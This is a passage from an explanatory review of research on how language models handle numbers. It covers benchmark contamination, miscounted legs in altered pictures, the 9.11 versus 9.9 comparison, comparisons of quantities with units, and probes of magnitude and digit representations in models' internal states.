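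The gap often grew as the prompt included more examples, which Razeghi and colleagues see as a further sign that the model relies on patterns in its training text. But part of this growth is automatic, because the gap can't be larger than the accuracy on the most frequent numbers. A model that gets almost everything wrong will therefore have a small gap.

These models were small by current standards, and the effect may differ in size in newer ones. Still, the results suggest that a model that does well on DROP's football passages may do worse with less familiar numbers. Most distances in those passages are whole numbers under 100, which are among the numbers that models have read most often.

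### Test material in the training text

Contamination means that a model's training text includes material from a test. Brown and colleagues checked GPT-3 for this by searching its training text for 13-word sequences that also appeared in test items, and flagged more than 90% of DROP's examples. When they inspected some of the matches, they found the passages in the training text, but not the questions and answers. The presence of the passages is unsurprising, since they come from Wikipedia, which was part of GPT-3's training text.

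Having read a DROP passage before gives a model only a small advantage, because the test includes the passage with each question and many of the answers don't appear in it. GPT-3's best F1 on DROP was 36.5, so familiarity with the passages was not enough to do well.

Newer models may also have been trained on the answers, because DROP's development set has been public since 2019. But a model that had memorized the reference answers would repeat their errors. In the recheck by Vendrow and colleagues, the average model matched the reference answer on only about 25 of the 47 faulty questions. This suggests that the models of early 2025 were not simply reproducing memorized answers, though they may have memorized some. The result is not evidence about later models.

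NumerSense hides only the number word in each source sentence, so a model trained on that sentence has also been trained on the answer. A 2002 paper described the source collection, Open Mind Common Sense, 18 years before the test appeared. People wrote the collection's sentences to record facts that are too obvious for most other text.

A search for 13-word sequences would miss most of this overlap, because the average test sentence has only 8.9 words. Exact matching would also miss the sentences that Lin and colleagues corrected.

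The original scores show little sign that models had memorized the sentences. BERT-Large got only 37.6% of the core probes right, and a model that remembered the collection word for word would have done far better. Contamination could still have helped some models. It would help most on the core probes, because Lin and colleagues themselves wrote the versions with added adjectives. Contamination is therefore one more possible reason models do worse on those versions.

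It is also unclear how much of this help would be unfair, since people also learn such facts by reading or hearing them. Contamination is a problem if the model can complete one particular sentence but can't state the same fact in other words.

### Remembered counts and altered pictures

A remembered count and an observed one usually agree, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which one a model used. Researchers can separate the two by showing altered pictures to a vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed one detail in pictures of familiar things, such as giving a chicken a third leg or an Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and then asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

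Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all answered every question correctly on a set of 66 unaltered pictures. The table shows their average accuracy on the main test, along with GPT-5's scores from a later run.

| Task | Pictures | Average of five models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs on animals with one extra leg | 273 | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| Parts of car and shoe logos | 207 | 6.1% | 15.0% |
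| Stars or stripes on flags | 120 | 9.3% | 25.8% |
| Pieces on a chessboard | 144 | 26.3% | 84.7% |
| Rows or columns on game boards | 84 | 2.3% | 18.2% |
| Marks in one odd cell of a patterned grid | 168 | 22.4% | 18.2% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 396 | 50.9% | 48.5% |

The five models average 17.05% overall. This includes the optical illusions, yes-or-no questions that a model could get right half the time by guessing. Without them, the average is 11.4%.

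Memory can't explain all of these errors. Vo and colleagues invented the patterned grids, so the models had no memorized count to rely on, but they still did badly. Their wrong answers often matched the pattern of the surrounding cells. None of the five models ever answered correctly about a Go board, but a normal board has 19 lines in each direction, which may be too many for them to count.

The animals are better evidence because they have only a few legs to count. When the models were wrong, they gave the usual number of legs 94% of the time. The legs were also clear enough for a much smaller model, Moondream-2B, to find. Moondream-2B marks the position of each object it finds, and when Vo and colleagues used the number of marks as its answer, it was right 74% of the time.

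Vo and colleagues also examined a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision, to see where the error arises. Its vision encoder converts the picture into lists of numbers, which the language model processes. A linear probe on the encoder's output distinguished four-legged mammals from five-legged ones with 95% accuracy, and a probe on the language model's last layer was 89% accurate. But the model's own answers were right only 50% of the time, because its answer for almost every five-legged animal was four.

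The probe's result suggests that the model had information about the number of legs and didn't use it. However, the five-legged pictures had been edited one extra time, so the probe may have detected traces of the editing as well as the legs. The model was also right only 66% of the time at telling four plain rectangles from five, so it was poor at counting even without a familiar animal to mislead it.

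Telling the five models to rely only on the picture raised their average by less than 2 points. GPT-4.1 improved much more on the animals, from 10% to 61%, when the prompt included a four-legged and a five-legged example and a hint that the next animal was unusual. But 68 of the 91 animals had five legs, so always answering "five" would have scored 75%. The improvement is weak evidence that GPT-4.1 had started to count.

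### Altered pictures in 2026

Newer models still make this error, though the results of a different test are less extreme. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures for *CounterCount*, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. They tested 16 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People, who saw each picture for only a few seconds, scored 98.9% and 97.5% by majority vote.

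Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures, at 96.9%, but it scored only 47.5% on the altered ones. Google's open model Gemma-4-31B did best on the altered pictures, at 64.6%.

The models gave the usual count in 77% of their errors on altered pictures. If they had picked wrong options at random, the share would have been about a third. It was still about 74% when models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list, so the options did not cause the pattern. Counting ability also mattered, since accuracy on altered pictures was 69% when the correct count was two and only 20% when it was seven or more.

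Alzahrani and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning in the main test. When they turned it on for four of the open models, accuracy rose by an average of only 3.8 points. They did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, found a similar drop on altered pictures that tested counts, colours, logos and medical scans. GPT-5's score fell from 78.3% to 46.7%. Their prompts stated the usual fact before asking about the picture, which deliberately made the test harder than a neutral question would be.

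All three studies show that models often give a remembered fact when the picture contradicts it, but they don't establish that the memory came from text. Vo and colleagues suspect it did, partly because accuracy fell by 4.5 points when they wrote the subject's name above the picture. But these models also train on ordinary pictures, in which most dogs have four legs. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question, the results barely changed, so recognising the animal in the picture was enough to produce the usual answer.

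Training can weaken the habit, at least when models count legs. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), two small Qwen models scored 0% on the altered animals from Vo and colleagues' test. After training on simple computer-drawn animals with varying numbers of legs, they scored 22% to 35%. They improved less, and less consistently, on altered pictures of other things.

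## Asking models which number or quantity is larger

Asking whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger supplies both numbers and tests only whether the model can order them, so a wrong answer has fewer possible causes than one on NumerSense or DROP. NumerSense requires knowledge of things such as ants and bicycles, and DROP requires finding the right numbers in a paragraph. A model that says a five-legged dog has four legs is probably recalling a fact about dogs, but it has no such fact to recall when it compares 9.11 and 9.9.

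Right answers are harder to interpret than wrong ones. Guessing between two numbers is correct half the time, so a model that scores 75% may have known only half of the answers and guessed the rest. A model can also get the answer from a rule about digits, without any sense of how far apart the numbers are.

### 9.11 against 9.9

*Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) notes that models that can solve much harder problems still make surprising mistakes, such as answering that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The larger number is 9.9, since it equals 9.90.

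Ni attributes the mistake to tokenization. A tokenizer often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". A model that compared only the last tokens would judge 9.11 to be larger, because 11 is greater than 9.

This can't explain the mistake in a model that reads one digit at a time, because such a model reads "11" as two tokens. It might instead wrongly apply the rule for whole numbers that more digits mean a larger number. In some kinds of text, 9.11 also correctly comes after 9.9. Version 9.11 of a program is newer than version 9.9, and 11 September comes after 9 September. Testing a single pair can't show which explanation is right, and this pair is now so well known that a recent model may have learned the answer from discussions of it.

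### Number Cookbook

Yang and colleagues built a much larger test from Chinese school curricula. It has 17 tasks and uses four kinds of numeral (whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation). Not every task works with every kind, so there are 41 combinations. Six of the tasks are arithmetic operations, two involve finding the larger or smaller of two numbers, six concern digits (such as finding the digit at a given position), and three are conversions.

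There are up to 1,000 questions for each combination and length, and some numbers have 100 digits. Yang and colleagues told eight models from 2023 and 2024 to answer immediately, without showing any working. GPT-4o and the Qwen2 models usually identified the larger of two whole numbers with up to 20 digits. Addition was harder, and GPT-4o's accuracy on it fell from nearly 100% for numbers of up to four digits to about 15% for numbers of 15 to 20 digits.

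The next table shows how often three smaller models correctly wrote out the larger of two decimals. Length here means the number of digits before or after the decimal point, whichever is greater.

| Model | Worked examples | Up to 10 digits | 11–20 | 21–60 | 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 44% | 47% | 28% | 15% |
| Llama-2-7B | 5 | 68% | 55% | 49% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 70% | 57% | 41% | 36% |
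| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 88% | 81% | 63% | 54% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0 | 68% | 72% | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen2-7B | 5 | 100% | 98% | 81% | 64% |

With five examples, Qwen2-7B got essentially all the shorter comparisons right. Most of its errors without examples must therefore have come from the unusual prompt, which asked for "the maximal number" and ended with an equals sign, rather than from an inability to compare decimals.

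Copying mistakes probably help explain the scores below 50%, since a model that accurately copied out either number at random would be right half the time. The answer had to match every digit, so a model that chose the right number but miscopied it was marked wrong. For the longest decimals, the models' answers were about 30 to 60 digits too long or too short.

The table gives mixed support to the tokenization explanation. Qwen2-7B splits numbers into single digits and did better when given examples than Llama-3.1-8B, which has tokens of up to three digits. But Llama-2-7B also splits numbers into single digits and did worst. Yang and colleagues trained small models from scratch to isolate the effect of the tokenizer, and single-digit tokens worked best, but they tested arithmetic, not comparison.

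One result suggests that models compare digits more than magnitudes. In the ordinary test with whole numbers, the two numbers usually differ in length, and the longer one is larger. In a harder version, they have the same length and begin with the same digits, like 12949 and 12961. A model that compared magnitudes should do better on the ordinary test, where the numbers are much further apart, but the models did better on the harder version.

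Yang and colleagues suggest that the models compare numbers digit by digit, which is easier when the digits already line up, and have trouble using the numbers' lengths. Qwen2 stated the length of short numbers with almost perfect accuracy, but its accuracy fell below 5% for long ones. The best models got most comparisons right for whole numbers of up to 20 digits, so the reversal probably comes mainly from numbers much longer than those in ordinary text.

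Brief fine-tuning on the test's tasks greatly improved Llama-3.1-8B, which then equalled or beat GPT-4o on both the ordinary and the harder comparisons. On numbers in scientific notation with 38 to 40 digits, it scored 97% to 98%, while GPT-4o scored 36% to 46%. A version trained to work through a short program line by line scored 100%, but writing out the steps made it about 17 times slower. GPT-4o's low score is therefore weak evidence of a limit on how well language models can learn to compare numbers.

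### NumericBench

In everyday use, a model often has to find numbers before it can compare them. *Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced NumericBench to test this. The benchmark covers six abilities: recognising numbers, arithmetic, retrieval, comparison, summary and logical reasoning. The numbers appear in long lists, stock records, weather records, sequences, simple sums and strings of mixed letters and digits.

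In one comparison question, the model must find which position between 20 and 80 in a list holds the smallest number. In another, it must find the date with the highest air pressure among days with cloud cover below 9%. The lists average about 3,700 tokens, and the stock and weather records about 27,500. Each question has eight options, so guessing would score 12.5%.

The table shows some of the results. The retrieval column is for questions about lists, such as where a particular number first appears.

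| | Retrieval, lists | Comparison, lists | Comparison, stocks | Comparison, weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.8% | 19.5% | 11.7% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 44.6% | 25.1% | 14.8% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.2% | 27.0% | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 30.6% | 33.0% | 64.2% |
| Three students | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models are poor at recognising which numbers are larger, but the retrieval scores suggest a simpler problem. Finding where −3095 first appears requires no judgement of size, yet no model in the table answered even half of such questions correctly. A model that identified the smallest number in a list but miscounted its position would also get the comparison question wrong.

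The six abilities also overlap. One weather question classed as retrieval is when the dew point first dropped below 9.15°C, and answering it requires comparing a series of temperatures with that number. GPT-4o scored 15.4% on weather retrieval and 64.2% on weather comparison, so the labels don't reliably separate finding numbers from comparing them. NumericBench is good evidence that the models of 2024 handled long tables badly, but it is a weak test of whether they understood magnitude.

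Li and colleagues tested no reasoning models, partly because of the cost. DeepSeek-R1 was also unavailable at the time.

### Results for models from 2026

Ni ran both suites on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, testing Gemini 3 at minimal and high reasoning settings. The first two columns below give accuracy across all the Number Cookbook tasks, not just comparison. The last column is for a NumericBench test on lists.

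| Model | Number Cookbook, shorter numbers | Number Cookbook, longer numbers | NumericBench, lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% | 69.2% |

Reasoning helped Gemini 3 most with longer numbers, but the model used about 21 times as many tokens per question as it did without reasoning. The gain was about 29 percentage points on tasks that require a procedure, such as addition, and 9 on a group of tasks that includes comparison and conversion. The reason may be that written steps mainly help a model keep track of a long calculation.

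Claude Opus 4.6 accurately compared much longer decimals than the other two models could, while GPT-5.4 did well on whole numbers. Ni states that leading models still make the 9.11 mistake, but failures on very long decimals don't show that they do.

Some of these scores look too low to reflect ability. Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning scored only 26.4% on variations of GSM8K's school word problems, while GPT-5.4 scored 96.8%. Ni reports that leading models exceed 95% on the original problems. A fault in collecting or marking the answers could explain the gap, and possibly Claude's 33.9% on lists too. Ni also counts 44 combinations in Number Cookbook instead of 41. The ranking of the models is therefore unreliable, though the drop on longer numbers agrees with the earlier results.

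### Comparing quantities with units

Questions with units can test whether a model compares numerals or quantities, because the larger numeral can belong to the smaller quantity. Sasaki and colleagues asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" They define the Quantity Margin as log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂, where r is a numeral and s is the size of its unit. This is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the first quantity to the second, so it is negative when the second is larger. The margin for this pair is −0.04, which means that 110 cm is about 92% of 1.2 m. A margin of 0.2 in either direction means that one quantity is about 1.6 times the other.

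The researchers used metric lengths, imperial lengths, metric masses, and mixtures of metric and imperial units for length and mass. The numerals ranged from 0.001 to just under 10,000, all in ordinary decimal notation, so there were no pairs like 5.7 × 10^2 and 580. They tested five base models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and two Qwen3 models trained to follow instructions.

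All seven models became less accurate as the margin approached zero. The table shows one set of results for two answer formats, averaged over positive and negative margins.

| Size of margin | Larger quantity divided by smaller | Model writes the quantity | Model chooses A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 1 to 1.6 | 77% | 80.5% |
| 0.2–0.5 | 1.6 to 3.2 | 87.5% | 92% |
| 0.5–1 | 3.2 to 10 | 92.5% | 98% |
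| 1–2 | 10 to 100 | 100% | 100% |

The order of the quantities had little effect on which one Qwen3-4B-Base chose. When Sasaki and colleagues swapped them, the model chose the same quantity 93.9% of the time. Removing zeros from the end of a numeral, such as changing 1.230 to 1.23, changed the model's choice in only 1.7% of the affected questions.

Close pairs would be harder both for a model that converted units with small errors and for one that weighed separate cues, so we can't tell from the fall in accuracy which method the models use.

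### Predicting the models' preferences

To separate these possibilities, Sasaki and colleagues measured how strongly a model preferred one answer over the other. They took the average log-probability per token of the first quantity as an answer and subtracted that of the second. A positive result means the model prefers the first quantity, and a larger one means a stronger preference.

They then fitted simple linear models to predict this preference, each given different information about the question. If a language model converts quantities to a common scale, the true margin should predict its preferences well. If it uses separate cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger should be better predictors.

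The table shows how much of the variance in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences each fitted model explained for metric lengths. Close pairs are those with a margin between −0.2 and 0.2.

| Information given to the fitted model | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| True margin | 69% | 2% |
| Size of each quantity on a common scale | 69% | 4% |
| Exact number difference and exact unit difference | 71% | 6% |
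| Only which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

For close pairs, the two yes-or-no cues explained 76% of the variance, while the true margin explained only 2%. The exact differences explained only 6%, so reducing each difference to its direction helped. Cues based on a numeral's first digit and its number of digits explained at most 19% of the variance for close pairs.

But this comparison is biased against the true margin, because a linear model must predict almost no preference when the margin is almost zero. A language model that compared lengths accurately could still strongly prefer 1.21 m to 1.20 m. Its preference would then jump from one side to the other as the margin crossed zero, and a straight line can't fit that jump.

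Sasaki and colleagues therefore also fitted small neural networks, which can follow curves and jumps. The true margin then explained 36% of the variance for close pairs, while the separate number and unit differences explained 74%, a gap about half as large as before.

Some of the cues' success is also consistent with models comparing the quantities correctly. When both quantities have the same unit, the larger numeral is always the right answer. When the units differ by a factor of ten or more, the two cues always conflict on close pairs. For example, 110 cm has the larger numeral, but 1.2 m has the larger unit.

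A model that used only these two cues would get the same-unit pairs right and about half of the others. It would reach the 77% accuracy for close pairs only if slightly more than half of those pairs shared a unit. That seems unlikely with at least four units to choose from, so the language model probably also had some finer information.

The results were similar for imperial lengths and for both sets of masses, but not for lengths that mixed metric and imperial units. For close pairs in that set, the two yes-or-no cues had no predictive value. This may be because a metre is only about 9% longer than a yard, so knowing which unit is larger is much less useful. Accounting for the rough sizes of the differences raised the variance explained to 30%.

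### Altering the number and unit differences

A cue can predict a model's preferences without causing them, so Sasaki and colleagues altered the models' internal states. They trained a method to find one part of the state that corresponded to the number difference and another for the unit difference. They then replaced these parts with the matching parts from two other questions and checked whether the answer changed as predicted.

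Suppose the first replacement comes from a question comparing 500 with 5, where the number difference is +2. The second comes from a question comparing millimetres with metres, where the unit difference is −3. The total is −1, so the model should now choose the second quantity, whatever the original question was.

Qwen3-4B-Base's answers matched the prediction 89% of the time, averaged over three layers, compared with 50% expected by chance. A similar test of the common-scale account, replacing parts trained to correspond to the total size of each quantity, worked 81% of the time on the same questions. Replacing separate parts for the two numerals and two units worked 78% of the time.

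The replacements worked best at the end of the second unit, by which point the model had read both quantities. Swapping the two parts, or choosing parts at random, reduced the success rate to about chance. The interventions are good evidence that the number difference and the unit difference influence the answer, but the 81% suggests the model also has usable information about the quantities on a common scale.

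### Rough cues or a common scale

The formula for the margin allows two correct methods. A model can first combine each numeral with its unit and then compare the totals:

(log r₁ + log s₁) − (log r₂ + log s₂).

Or it can compare the numerals and the units separately and add the results:

(log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂).

Both methods always give the right answer if the model calculates exactly. The interventions favour the second method, but they don't show that the model's cues are rough, because the researchers used the exact differences to predict the new answers. The fitted models are evidence that the cues are rough, because the directions of the differences predicted preferences better than their exact values did.

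Together, the experiments make it likely that these models compare numerals and units partly separately, and that the comparison is often rough. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also convert between units, and that their tests can't identify the exact calculation.

Model size made no consistent difference among the models tested, the largest of which has 32 billion parameters, far fewer than some current models. For metric lengths, the yes-or-no cues explained 44%, 37% and 35% of the variance that the true margin did not explain in Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, respectively. In Olmo 3, they explained 39% with 7 billion parameters and 44% with 32 billion.

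Writing out reasoning may matter more than model size. Sasaki and colleagues also looked at answers from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model that reasons in text before answering. Asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it converted the first length to 45.97 mm and correctly chose the second, which is only 1% longer. For an easy pair, it wrote that one length was far larger. Sasaki and colleagues report only selected examples, not overall accuracy, but the examples show that even a small model can convert units explicitly when it writes out its reasoning. They did not repeat their main analysis on reasoning models, because the comparison may be spread over many generated tokens.

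*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested more generally how reliably leading models answer easy questions. It gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in groups of four. The models could solve nearly all of them when given several attempts, but they were often inconsistent across repeated attempts and small changes to a question. One correct answer about 9.11 and 9.9 therefore doesn't show that a model will always get it right. But the failures were concentrated in basic visual perception, so they are only weak evidence that these models would make mistakes when comparing written numbers.

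## What models' internal states show about magnitude

A model that wrongly picks 9.11 as larger than 9.9 may have no usable representation of the numbers' sizes, or it may have one and fail to use it when answering. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from answers alone, so they have looked for representations of size inside models, usually with probes.

### Early probes of number embeddings

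Wallace and colleagues tested how well NAQANet, the 2019 DROP model, could compare numbers by changing the numbers in its input. If every distance in a passage increases by the same amount, the longest field goal is still the longest, so a model that compares sizes should give the same answer.

NAQANet scored 67.7 on DROP's superlative questions. Its score fell only to 64.1 when researchers added a number from 1 to 20 to every number in a passage, but it fell to 40.4 when they added a number from 21 to 100, and to 32.0 when they multiplied by a number from 11 to 100. These drops suggest that NAQANet had learned the order of the numerals common in football reports rather than a general way to compare numbers. Training it on passages with altered numbers doubled its score on superlative questions with larger numbers.

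They then trained probes to find the largest of five numbers of similar size, recover a number's value, or add two numbers, given only the numbers' embeddings. They trained each probe on 80% of the whole numbers in a range and tested it on the rest.

The table shows how often the probes found the largest of five numbers. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. GloVe, like word2vec, gives each word one fixed embedding, while ELMo builds embeddings from characters. For the last two columns, the probe was trained on numbers from 0 to 150 and tested on larger ones.

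| Embeddings | 0–99 | 0–999 | 0–9,999 | 151–160, after training on 0–150 | 151–200, after training on 0–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16% | 23% | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Untrained character network | 97% | 87% | 84% | 80% | 41% |
| GloVe | 90% | 78% | 72% | 19% | 21% |
| ELMo | 98% | 88% | 76% | 65% | 38% |
| BERT | 95% | 62% | 52% | 35% | 14% |

Wallace and colleagues conclude that all the pre-trained embeddings contain information about magnitude. The second row complicates this, because probes did about as well with a character network that has random weights, and so has learned nothing about numbers, as they did with ELMo. The network passes on enough information about the digits for the probe to learn their order itself. GloVe is better evidence because it treats each numeral as a single word and has no access to its digits, so any information about size in its embeddings must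 come from the text around the numerals.

Outside the training range, probes on GloVe did no better than guessing. Probes trained to recover the values of numbers from −500 to 500 were also badly wrong on larger numbers, and with BERT they usually gave a value near the top of the training range. These failures could come from the probes as well as the embeddings, since a probe can fit a curve that works only between −500 and 500.

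### Reading size from a language model

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) applied linear probes to the internal states of large language models given addition problems. The probes could recover the input numbers, and adding a suitable vector to a state changed the model's output.

Yuchi and colleagues used the same approach to find out whether models represent 5.7 × 10^2 and 580 on one scale. They generated 11,200 pairs of numbers with two to nine digits and wrote one number in each pair in scientific notation. They took the internal state h at each numeral's last token and fitted the linear probe ŷ = w · h + b to the base-2 logarithm of the value x by minimising

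Σ (log₂ x − ŷ)² + λ‖w‖².

The second term discourages large weights, which would let the probe fit accidents of the training examples. They fitted a separate probe at each layer and converted its typical error into a percentage:

relative error = 2^(median of |ŷ − log₂ x|) − 1.

For Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the best probe had a median error of 2.3% on the generated questions, which would turn 580 into about 567 or 593. On numerals in scientific papers, the median error was 19.06%, which would turn 580 into about 487 or 691.

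The probe for the generated questions explained over 99.8% of the variance in the logarithms. That figure is high partly because the numbers ran from tens to hundreds of millions. If they were evenly spread within each length, a probe that registered only the number of digits would explain about 99% of the variance, but its median error would be about 58%. The actual probe's median error was 2.3%, which is good evidence that the model's internal state also reflects the leading digits.

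On the scientific papers, a more realistic test, the probe explained only 51% of the variance. Half of its errors were larger than 19%, some evidently much larger. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers in papers play many roles, which the model may represent in different ways. They also attribute the 2.3% partly to the probe fitting one fixed form of question.

Probes transferred poorly between notations. One trained on ordinary decimals explained 56% of the variance for scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation explained 34% for decimals. A probe trained on both worked well on both, but this doesn't prove that the model uses a common scale. The model could store the size of decimals in one part of its state and the size of numerals in scientific notation in another, and a single probe could add the two parts together.

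### Comparisons that models get wrong in their answers

Yuchi and colleagues also trained a probe to predict which number in a pair was larger from the model's internal state at the end of the question. They compared the probe's accuracy with that of the model's own answers when given one worked example, then fine-tuned each model on the 8,000 training questions. The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,600 held-out questions.

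| Model | Probe | Own answers | Own answers, fine-tuned | Own answers, fine-tuned with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 98.44 | 50.81 | 94.44 | 94.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.44 | 50.00 | 95.69 | 99.31 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.50 | 53.44 | 87.75 | 90.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.81 | 55.06 | 96.44 | 95.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.62 | 57.81 | 86.69 | 89.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.38 | 64.19 | 84.06 | 95.19 |
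| Qwen3-8B | 98.88 | 70.00 | 96.19 | 99.00 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | – | 92.12 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 94.19 | – | – |

The probes were right 96% of the time on average, while the seven small models' own answers were right only 57% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. The same models compared two numbers perfectly when both were in the same notation. The researchers couldn't probe GPT-4.1 because OpenAI does not release its internal states, but its answers were about as accurate as the small models' probes.

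This comparison favours the probes, which had 8,000 labelled examples while the models had one. Some models seem not to have understood the task from that one example. Llama-2 always chose the number in the same position as the example's correct answer, and it switched to the other position when the researchers swapped the example's numbers. Its score of 50.81% is therefore evidence that it copied a format, and is a poor measure of its ability to compare numbers. Every model improved with more examples, but gained little after about five.

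Fine-tuning the models on the same 8,000 examples as the probes raised the models' average to 91.6% and shrank the 39-point gap to about 5 points. Most of the gap therefore came from how the models had learned to answer rather than from missing information, though fine-tuning may also have improved the information in their internal states.

Close pairs were hard in every condition. When the numbers were within about 15% of each other, predicting each number's size separately and then comparing the predictions was no better than guessing. The probe trained directly on comparisons did much better on such pairs in four of the seven models. Its advantage over the separate predictions suggests that those four models had already compared the numbers. The probe's success alone would not suggest this, because a linear probe can subtract and so could compare two sizes stored in the final state itself.

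Even with five examples, the small models performed close to chance when two numbers differed by less than about 7%, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini were right 75% to 85% of the time. Some of the failures were probably due to imprecision, not just to a failure to express what the model had computed.

To test whether better internal information leads to better answers, Yuchi and colleagues added the comparison probe's error to the quantity that fine-tuning minimises:

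total loss = language-model loss + 0.02 × probe loss.

This pushes the model towards states from which a linear probe can read the comparison. Average accuracy rose by another 3.2 points, although Llama-3.1 got slightly worse. The gain came from extra training on the comparison itself, and adding the error of the probe that predicts each number's size did not help. Yuchi and colleagues take the gain as evidence that better internal knowledge causes better answers, but it is weak evidence that a more accurate sense of magnitude would improve a model's answers.

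### Weber's law

People find it harder to tell two quantities apart when their ratio is close to 1. Weber's law, from 1834, states this as

ΔS / S = k,

where S is a quantity, ΔS is the smallest difference a person can reliably detect and k is a constant called the Weber fraction. With a fraction of 0.2, someone who can just tell 10 from 12 can just tell 100 from 120. For numbers, the human fraction is about 0.10 to 0.25. A logarithmic scale would produce this pattern, because it puts equal ratios at equal distances.

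*Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reported that models space numbers roughly this way, with consecutive numbers closer together as they get larger. In March 2026, *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, by the independent researcher Jon-Paul Cacioli, examined whether this spacing predicts behaviour. Cacioli tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and later added Qwen-2.5-7B, also instruction-tuned.

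He put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into simple sentences and measured the distance between the models' internal states for every pair. He checked whether these distances followed the difference between the numbers or the difference between their logarithms. Logarithms fitted better at every layer in the second half of each model. In the Llama layers that fitted best, the measured distances had a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with the differences between logarithms, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for the differences between the numbers themselves.

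In the behavioural test, the models chose the larger of two quantities written in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". The last column gives their accuracy on pairs of ordinary numerals.

| Model | Accuracy, different forms | Estimated Weber fraction | Accuracy, ordinary numerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 78.5% | 0.20 | 99.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.8% | 0.53 | 50.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.9% | 0.18 | 99.9% |

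All three models had logarithmic spacing, but only Llama and Qwen had a Weber fraction in the human range, so the spacing did not predict behaviour. Even for those two, the resemblance to people is doubtful. The 95% interval for the Weber fraction runs from 0.04 to 0.36 for Llama and from 0.04 to 1.53 for Qwen. Llama was right 75% of the time when the quantities differed by 5% and 89% when one was three times the other. A person with a Weber fraction of 0.2 would be close to guessing at the 5% difference and almost always right at the threefold difference.

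The test's format seems a likely cause of Mistral's 50% on ordinary numerals, because both Llama and Mistral got more than 97% right in another of Cacioli's experiments that also used ordinary numerals. Cacioli argues that the format was not to blame, and attributes the score to a missing link between Mistral's internal states and its answers.

The models' internal states for durations and distances were also spaced logarithmically, yet Llama and Mistral did no better than chance when comparing these quantities. This spacing, too, may not reflect magnitude, because the durations ran from one second to one year in mixed units, and states grouped by unit would look roughly logarithmic. A further check supports this explanation: states for equal amounts in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, were less similar than states for different amounts in the same unit. Cacioli had planned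 to repeat the tests with a single unit if this happened, but did not.

He also altered the models' internal states to test whether the models used the spacing. Pushing Llama's state at layer 5 towards larger or smaller numbers changed its answers 4.1 times as much as pushing it in random directions, though the average change in probability was only 2.8 percentage points. At layer 23, where the spacing was most clearly logarithmic, the ratio was just 1.2. The ratio varied much less in Mistral, from 2.9 at an early layer to 2.3 at a late one. The direction from smaller to larger numbers is uncertain, because each state contains 4,096 values and a linear probe can therefore fit 26 numbers perfectly in many different ways.

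### Digit-by-digit encoding

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, propose that models store each digit separately. They started from a pattern in models' mistakes. When adding 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which equals 833, Llama 3 8B is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. About 80% of its errors in such sums affected only one digit, often not the last, whereas a model that added approximate magnitudes should usually miss by a small amount.

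Comparisons gave similar results. When two numbers below 1,000 differed only in the last digit, Llama 3 was right 94% of the time, compared with 97% when they differed only in the tens digit and 92% when they differed only in the hundreds digit. A noisy sense of magnitude should make differences in the hundreds digit by far the easiest to judge, so this is strong evidence that the model doesn't compare numbers by overall size alone.

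To read the digits, Levy and Geva placed the values 0 to 9 evenly around a circle:

digit d → (cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10)).

Researchers trained a probe for each digit position to predict the digit's point on a circle from the model's internal state. On held-out numbers up to 2,000, these probes recovered all of a number's digits 91% of the time in Llama 3 and 92% in Mistral-7B. A probe that placed the whole number on a single circle was right less than 1% of the time.

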